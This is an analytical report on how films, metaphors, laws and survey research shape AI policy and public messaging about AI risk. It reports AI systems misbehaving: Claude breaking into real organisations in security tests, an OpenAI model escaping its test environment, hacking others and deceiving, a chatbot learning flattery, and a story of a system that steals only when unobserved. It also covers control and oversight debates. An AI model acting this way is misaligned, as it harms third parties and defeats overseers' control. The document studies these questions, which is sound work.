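People tell a similar story about the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report, Boak and O'Brien (2023) write that Biden had spent part of a weekend watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. Its villain is a sentient, rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in the film.

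Other people repeated the claim in stronger forms that Reed's remark doesn't support. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Stanley's *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, describes a major act of AI regulation as "motivated, in part" by a leader watching the film.

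Boak and O'Brien also describe months of preparation. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. In June, a month before the film opened in cinemas, Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco. Boak and O'Brien trace the order's plan for labelling AI-generated content to fake pictures Biden had seen of himself and his dog, and to software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

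The order does resemble the film in one provision, which required reports on very capable models and listed evading human control through deception, as the Entity does, among its examples of dangerous abilities. But AI researchers had warned about this long before the film, and the order's other examples were helping people make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The film may have made the subject more vivid to Biden, but there is no evidence that it changed the order.

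### Naming a film to dismiss a danger

Officials also cite films as examples of what not to worry about. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), a House of Lords committee complained that many of the hopes and fears about AI were out of step with reality. It wrote that popular culture would lead a non-specialist to picture a humanoid robot, perhaps a murderous one. Witnesses who worked on AI told the committee that Hollywood and inaccurate reporting had made the public too negative about it. The committee concluded that the real opportunities and risks were much more mundane, though still pressing.

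That was a fair description of the AI systems of 2018, most of which sorted, scored or recommended things. But a danger can be real even if people picture it unrealistically. Even if no robot will march through London with a gun, a program might still be able to do serious harm over the internet. The committee's judgment also dated quickly. Eight years later, a British prime minister told another parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

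David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a 2025 podcast that he was less worried about the future of *The Terminator* than about that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which people in power use technology to control what everyone else believes. His reasons for fearing the second future don't make the first less likely. A country could suffer from both, and a government that wanted to control what people read would have reason to build very capable systems quickly.

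Officials can also use a film title to introduce a danger they take seriously. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of whether to build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Officials who use film titles this way expect their listeners to know the stories, but that doesn't show that the stories formed the officials' own opinions. The University of Cambridge says researchers on its AI narratives project alerted policymakers to how stories influence people's views of AI, but the university doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result.

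### How a metaphor suggests a rule

Metaphors may matter more than films, because lawmakers and judges have to decide which existing rules apply to a new technology. In *AI is like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews 55 analogies for AI and some of their policy implications. He argues that analogies can affect a technology at every stage, from what engineers build and academics study to what politicians debate and courts decide. Comparing AI to something familiar puts it in a category that already has laws, government agencies and experts.

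An older dispute over encryption shows how much can depend on this choice. Until 1996, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so publishing it abroad required an arms export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that computer code was speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, which gave the same code constitutional protection.

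People who compare AI to a weapon usually recommend weapons controls such as treaties, licences, inspections and export limits. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports that Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, likens superintelligent AI to nuclear weapons. He backs a campaign by the organisation ControlAI, which wants governments to formally recognise such systems as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). The comparison conveys how large the danger might be, but it can also misdescribe it. A bomb doesn't choose its own target, so someone who takes the comparison literally will ask who has the weapon and overlook the danger that worries Browne and his allies, which is that the system might act by itself and evade human control.

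If AI is a product, the natural remedies are safety standards, recalls and lawsuits. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's death. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about faults in its design, and declined at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful, but courts mostly act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

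Keeping a tiger is a better comparison for unintended actions. The keeper is traditionally liable if the tiger escapes and injures a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The court does not need to find that either the keeper or the tiger intended the harm. The analogy has limits, since a tiger doesn't write computer code and developers have far more influence over an AI than a keeper has over a tiger's nature. But it shows that the law can assign liability for something that acts unpredictably without deciding what kind of mind it has.

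Court rulings are better evidence of influence than anecdotes about films, because judges have to write down their reasoning. But a metaphor may justify a position rather than cause someone to hold it. Bernstein had an obvious reason to call his program speech, and a company facing a lawsuit has the same reason. Maas suggests that policymakers notice which analogies they are using and what each leaves out, not that they give up analogies.

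### What officials report, and what they click on

Surveys could show whether officials share the public's ideas about AI, but existing surveys have mostly measured opinions. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular, and published the results in 2025. The officials expected AI to bring benefits such as innovation, but also to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Most supported government oversight, and support among Republicans grew to a majority between the two surveys. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

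These officials worried most about things that people do with AI. This is compatible with seeing AI as a neutral tool, but it may only reflect their work, since a county or city official is more likely to have to decide about surveillance cameras than about a system that escapes its developers. Opinion has probably also changed since 2023. The politicians who have joined ControlAI's campaign can't show what policymakers in general think now, because those who disagree with the campaign don't sign up.

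To test what attracts legislators' attention, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered expert information or gave a plainer message. Legislators followed up on the story and the expert information at about the same rate, and on both more often than on the plainer message. This supports the part of the *WarGames* account in which a story draws attention to a problem. However, the experiment measured whether legislators clicked on links, not how they voted, and its stories were not about robots becoming conscious.

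### Which machine the law has in mind

A law shows which dangers legislators provided for, though not what they privately believe about machines. Many rules treat AI as a tool that a person misuses. The Take It Down Act, which became American law in 2025, punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Treating AI as a tool is right for this law's purpose, because the image generator has no part in deciding whom to humiliate.

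The same assumption is common in general debates about AI, where it fits less well. In a British debate in December 2025 (Westminster Brief), a speaker attributed the damage from AI to "simple oversight" in some cases and "deliberate misuse" in others. In a House of Lords debate a month later (Parallel Parliament, 2026), another speaker wanted policies to "prevent AI being used for crimes". None of these phrases covers a system that breaks into a company while doing a legitimate job. A few sentences from a speech are weak evidence of how someone thinks, though, and the December speaker was describing harm that had already happened.

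California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both people misusing AI and AI acting outside human control. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These include the risk that a model gives expert help to someone making a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

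That last clause only partly avoids the question of whether a model has a mind. Murder and theft normally require intent, so a court would have to imagine a human who did what the model did and decide what that person would have intended. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If "deceive" implies a wish to mislead, a company could argue that its model has no wishes and so cannot deceive, but if it means only producing false information that defeats a control, the company can check the model's records for it.

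Policymakers can also recognise a danger without having a rule that covers it. When Claude broke into real organisations during Anthropic's security tests, nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. California's SB 53 would therefore probably not have required the company to report those incidents, even though the models did things their developer hadn't intended. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that California still has to decide how to implement the law, and that its choices matter well beyond the state.

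Anthropic's proposal for a federal law sets a similarly high bar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. These limits keep officials from blocking a product over a minor fault, but they also exclude small incidents, which may be the only warning of a larger one.

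The draft SAFE AI Act is closer to the rule that makes a tiger's owner liable for the harm it does. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If Claude broke into a company's systems, the company would have a claim against Anthropic without having to prove that anyone intended harm. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

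The sponsors of a proposed AI safety law cite real incidents rather than films. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Her complaint shows that a legislator can now argue for a law about a model's own behaviour by pointing to something that happened. It doesn't prove what persuaded her, because politicians choose the reasons they give in public.

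None of these provisions depends on whether an AI is conscious or hostile. The same is true of a 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, that would have officials study whether AI systems could "exceed human oversight or operational control". Legal texts have to specify events that an inspector or a court can check, which may be why these don't include the idea that a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous.

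### Whose objectives?

Disagreement about responsibility also extends to official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", and both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act use that wording. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that definitions since 2019 have gradually obscured the role of designers and developers. He warns that a report by a United Nations panel will carry this omission into national policies.

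Salvaggio is right that companies build and train these systems, and that a definition that doesn't mention people makes this easier to forget. But the 2019 definition was too narrow. Nobody at OpenAI defined flattery as an objective for ChatGPT, so a regulator using that definition might have concluded that ChatGPT had no such objective. Lawmakers can accept that systems learn aims nobody chose and still hold the systems' makers responsible. The SAFE AI Act would do both, with separate provisions for defining AI and assigning liability.

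### "Humans must always retain control"

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham listed four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' work. AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

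The last guardrail is about misuse, but the first is about the behaviour of the system itself. Burnham's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He told MPs that he had drawn on conversations with the heads of AI companies and on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), from which he read two passages. The letter warns that AI's abilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by one of his questioners (Byrne, 2026). This warning is about people failing to keep up with AI, and it does not depend on AI resenting them.

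Like the poll questions about human control, the principle doesn't specify which humans should be in control. Burnham partly answered this when he said that elected governments should shape AI's future. The same week, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. A government and a company can both endorse that goal while each expects to be in charge.

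It also doesn't define control, which could mean approving each action an AI takes, watching it and intervening occasionally, or only having the power to shut it down. If an AI agent takes thousands of steps an hour, someone who has to approve every one will soon stop reading them, so the strictest form of control could be the weakest in practice. PauseAI, a campaign group, quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on "passive loss of control", which can happen when people stop exercising proper oversight. The off switch would still work, but nobody would be paying enough attention to use it.

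The first guardrail, that AI must do what people want, also requires something nobody can yet guarantee. In a letter quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, AISI states that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit every advanced model now in use. Regulators would have to replace it with something they can measure, such as how often a model ignores an instruction to stop or how quickly its developer notices.

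Since 2013, campaigners have asked governments to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that can select targets. The phrase helped countries with very different interests discuss the subject, but after more than a decade of talks they still disagreed about what it required. A narrower promise was easier to make. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a binding treaty, but it covered a single decision, so it is clear what would violate it.

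Burnham defends his principles as the start of a conversation. If countries adopt them, he told the committee, "then we are all talking the same language". He added that people inside the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. Governments can accept a broad principle before they agree on the technical details, and a leader who has endorsed it publicly will find it harder to defend a system that nobody can stop. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but only with the United States and China on board. Both are more likely to accept a vague principle than a detailed one.

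The details may come from technical bodies. AISI plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would allow a government centre to make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that the centre could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. To do so, it would have to specify which decisions about a new model's development a person must make, and how much that person must understand about them.

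## Which ways of explaining AI risk the survey evidence supports

A message about AI risk can make people more worried, win their support for a policy, or help them understand the danger. It can also achieve one of these aims while undermining another. A story about a robot that hates its makers might frighten readers and convince them that every AI needs an off switch, but also strengthen the belief that only a hostile machine is dangerous.

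Most of the research measures worry or policy support, which takes only a question or two. Understanding is harder to measure, because agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't show that someone understands misalignment. Someone who does should be able to apply the idea to a new case, for instance by working out how a chatbot might learn to flatter people though nobody asked it to.

### Articles about benefits and risks

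Hou and colleagues included their alarming text partly because an earlier experiment had shown that articles about AI's risks can change people's opinions. In that experiment, about 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI in May 2024 and then answered questions about AI. Before the questions, all but one group also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and the other covered the same subjects pessimistically.

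The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. Support for government regulation rose by only 0.21 points after the article on risks and did not fall after the article on benefits. The article on risks also made readers less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, which few people who warn about AI would want.

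One danger in that article was harm from unfeeling robots, so it may have raised concern partly through the image of the cold machine. Nobody asked readers afterwards how they thought AI worked. The effects are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the comparison group had no article to skip, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

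Shorter messages have had much smaller effects. In 2021 James Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences, some with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% after a hopeful sentence and 55% after one that mentioned the end of humanity.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited Americans and some Britons through Prolific between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.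 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The headlines didn't lower ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, and in February they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophes throughout.

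One result did suggest distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed statistical significance, and they found no such drop in the larger June experiment.

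This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care much less about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. Participants could rate every risk highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so one subject could still crowd out another.

### Reasons to act

Campaigners also worry that people will believe warnings about extinction and do nothing. In the June 2026 poll that Jain describes, far more voters thought extinction likely than named AI as a top issue. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should start with harms closer to people's lives. The researchers worked for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI risk.

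In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important.

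Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The paper's summary, which also appears in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographic groups. In the detailed results, however, existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

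Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular one can greatly lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, people picked mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The existential risk messages may also have been weak examples of that theme.

The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so one would come first even if none of them worked. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw a political remedy. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be the most compelling theme but not the one that gets people to write to a politician.

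Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why appeals to existential risk are weak: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

A January 2026 survey suggests that the third reason matters most. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. They asked which harms should bring major fines or penalties for an AI company. 70% wanted penalties if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Loss of control drew about as much support for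 penalties as a teenager's death when it was presented as a specific event with a known victim. But the question assumed that the harm had already happened, so people could support penalties without believing that it would happen.

### Support for rules

In polls on AI policy, support depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Between 59% and 78% chose or supported federal oversight, depending on the question. The institute attributes this range to framing, but the questions also described different policies, from national-security tests to mandatory safety standards.

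A pair of questions about data centres is a cleaner test. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no special rules for AI, 57% preferred the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules, only 38% preferred the identically worded ban. Advocates of a ban and advocates of safety rules could each cite this survey as proof of public support.

Agreement was highest, at 86%, for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, so people who think it is as simple as pulling out a plug would agree, as would people who fear that a capable system might resist it. Another question combined the claim that the risk of losing control was serious with the claim that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. The 84% who agreed may have been responding mainly to either claim.

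Toscano and Stone tested whether such opinions might affect elections. They randomly assigned each respondent a description of a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions on AI, then asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making companies liable for harm to children won support from both Trump and Harris voters. Because the assignment was random, the differences between positions show how the positions affected people's answers, but Toscano and Stone warn against treating those answers as forecasts of actual votes.

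### A real incident in place of famous names

The advice to start with everyday problems and build up to catastrophe comes partly from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, an American research firm, played messages to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants recorded their reactions by turning a dial as they listened, then discussed the messages. The report doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

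In the first round, in July 2026, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they now found the later part of the message plausible.

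The final script moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to the incident, then to possible catastrophes and finally to specific rules. Before the research, Engagious already expected this order to work, and it reports no test of any other. The evidence for including the incident is better, because the incident replaced something that had failed. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising.

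Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. A campaign for those rules alone might not have to persuade anyone that AI could cause a disaster.

The incident also reminded people of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. This isn't surprising, since the August script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. But it's unclear what participants learned. Some may have understood that a system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, while others may have concluded that an AI like Skynet now exists, and both groups would turn the dial the same way.

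### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation gives people more chance to understand an argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience then asked questions.

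*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, reports survey results from an event attended by about 180 people. The 89 who completed surveys both before and after estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

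Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater clarity. But an eloquent speaker can also make people more confident when they have misunderstood him, and the survey had no questions that would reveal a misunderstanding.

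The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title aren't typical. Some may also have felt they ought to report more worry after the talk, although their answers were anonymous.

### Tests that vary the explanation

None of these studies isolates the effect of the reason given for why an AI might do harm. A communicator could blame a hostile mind, a goal that fails to capture what people wanted, poorly tested engineering, or companies that cut corners to beat each other. No published experiment seems to have compared these four explanations while keeping the rest of the message the same, though two small projects come closest.

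The first is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 arguments, and gave a new estimate. The arguments came from a list that the group also published as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The argument closest to the usual account of misalignment is that people will build capable, goal-directed systems, fail to make the systems' goals compatible with human welfare, and end up in a world that the systems control.

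The eleventh argument was a dummy. It was presented as being about a threat to humanity but explained only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants found it the third most compelling, and it ranked third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two of the serious arguments.

In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest kept theirs the same. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for instance because change comes too fast for people to respond, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a rival agent or a second intelligent species. People may therefore not need to imagine a hostile mind to become more worried. But only about 45 people read each argument, and the one about music ranked above two about serious dangers, so the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

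*Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement on AI safety, describes the second project, a pilot study by Wilson. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts. Participants then reported how the text had changed their concern and support for federal regulation. The table gives the average changes, where 1 means "slightly more", 2 "moderately more" and 3 "much more".

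| Text | Concern | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| A child hires an adult to run a company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| People gradually lose control as companies compete | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The differences between the texts could easily be due to chance. The overall increase in concern is also hard to interpret, because participants could choose three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". People are also poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds. Reading times differed too, from about a minute and a half for the expert text to over four minutes for the story about losing control.

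The texts show why increased concern is a poor measure of how well a text explains AI risk. The text about literal goals compares AI to a genie in a lamp, which repeats the literal-servant model, a poor fit for today's chatbots. The expert text includes the claim that people who know more about AI worry more about catastrophe. This is at best half true, since Field found more concern among experts who knew more about AI safety, but most surveys find AI experts more optimistic than the public. Four in five readers of that text still said they had become more concerned.

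The story about losing control contains a better explanation. In the story, companies train away every misdeed they detect, so a system that used to steal at every opportunity learns to steal only when nobody will notice. It does this without malice, as a means to its assigned goal. Readers who understood this would know why good test results may not be reassuring. Wilson didn't check whether they understood it, and they may instead have remembered a later part of the story, in which a political party for AI rights takes over a small country.

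Field also gave AI experts different readings on safety. They liked an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best, but none of the readings, including that one, had a clear effect on their concern.

### The results by aim

| Test | Concern | Support for a policy or action | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles, 2024 | Rose after the article on risks | Support for regulation rose slightly | Not tested |
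| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose for catastrophes, with no consistent fall for present harms | Not in the main results | Not tested |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not tested | Jobs and children ranked highest, existential risk lowest | Not tested |
| AI Policy Institute | No message tested | 59% to 78% for oversight, depending on the question | Not tested |
| Toscano and Stone | No message tested | Liability for harm to children helped candidates | Not tested |
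| Engagious | A real incident made catastrophe more plausible | Specific rules were popular with or without fear of catastrophe | Not tested |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Average estimate rose by 6 points | Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | Not tested |
| AI Impacts | Average estimate rose by 1.3 points | Not tested | Asked only whether people understood the argument |
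| Wilson | 79% reported more | 81% reported more | Not tested |

The FrameWorks Institute's tests of definitions came closer to measuring understanding, but their questions didn't cover misalignment. Larger studies could include such questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined factual knowledge of AI and automation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They studied the politics of AI's economic effects, but the same approach would work for AI risk. Researchers could ask readers to predict what a system with a badly chosen reward would do, or to choose which of several safeguards would catch that behavior.

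### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflicts disappear when convincing people of a risk is treated as a separate aim from persuading them to act on it. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, but messages about extinction ranked last as a reason to act. The same person may find the danger more believable and still care more about keeping a job.

The evidence on expert warnings is harder to reconcile. Expert warnings were the least effective argument in the AI Impacts survey and failed with conservatives in the Engagious groups, but ranked second of four at raising concern in Wilson's pilot. The wording may explain part of this. The AI Impacts text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Participants' own estimates had averaged 24%, so the experts' figure may have pulled them down, as one reader of the survey pointed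 out. Wilson's text also mentioned 5%, but its readers only had to say whether they had become more worried. The Engagious script relied on company leaders, whom many Americans distrust, rather than independent scientists.

The answer format also affected people's responses in the AI Impacts survey. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People with a slider also changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with effects like these.

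Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction varies by audience. In 2023, 59% of Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey agreed with it, as did 70% of voters in a YouGov poll. Among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, and among people waiting to hear Soares speak in 2026, 93% did. A message can hardly raise agreement in an audience like the last one, where almost everyone already agrees.

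The date of a study matters because the news keeps changing what sounds plausible. When Hoes and Gilardi did their research in 2024, an AI that broke out of a test and hacked a company was hypothetical. In August 2026, Engagious could describe a real case. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In its latest survey, 34% of Americans included AI without prompting, so a headline saying that AI could cause extinction would not tell them anything new.

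Like the experiments on wording, all these tests of messages measured reactions immediately or soon afterwards, and none reports a follow-up a week or more later. An explanation that people understand might affect them for longer than a message that frightens them. Nobody has tested this for AI risk, but if true, it would be a practical reason to measure understanding.

### Choosing words because they persuade

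A message that reliably wins these tests might still be the wrong one to use, because testing for persuasion selects for whatever works, whether or not it is true. The article that mentioned unfeeling robots and the text that compared AI to a genie both had the effect a campaign would want. An AI company could use the same methods to find the most soothing description of its products, and it could afford more tests.

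Another objection is that campaigns may conceal their aims. Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophes, including extinction, but advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children because those themes work better. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and teenagers may not know that its organisers mainly want to control superintelligent machines. A parent who finds out later may feel used and trust the next warning less.

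Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the same laws can serve both purposes. Safety tests before release, independent audits and liability would protect teenagers from harmful chatbots and also help against more dangerous systems. They compare this to the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one political cause. They concede that a campaign about children may end with age limits on chatbots and nothing else. In that case the organisers would have misled people without getting what they wanted.

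A more general reply is that every message involves choosing what to say. A doctor who says "one in ten" because patients misunderstand percentages is also choosing words for their effect, and people don't usually call that manipulation. Starting with jobs is honest if the campaigner thinks jobs matter and is open about where the argument leads. The Engagious script meets the second condition, because it names the catastrophic risks and the rules it promotes. Campaigners can check a message by asking whether they could tell the audience why they chose their words without losing its trust.

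A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial's dismissal of these risks. A large enough disaster deserves discussion even if it is unlikely, and people who warn of a danger they believe in aren't fearmongering merely because the danger is frightening. But they do mislead people if they present a disputed probability as settled or choose a frightening image they know is inaccurate.

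The hardest choice is whether to include counterarguments. In the first round of its survey, AI Impacts listed them below each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates of the risk while only seven raised them. It left the counterarguments out of two later rounds, and estimates rose on average. Omitting them would suit a campaign that only wanted to raise concern, but it would leave readers less able to judge the risk for themselves, and they would probably hear the counterarguments later from someone who wants to reassure them. One reader of the survey suggested printing a reply after each counterargument, which might make estimates fall less and would tell people more.
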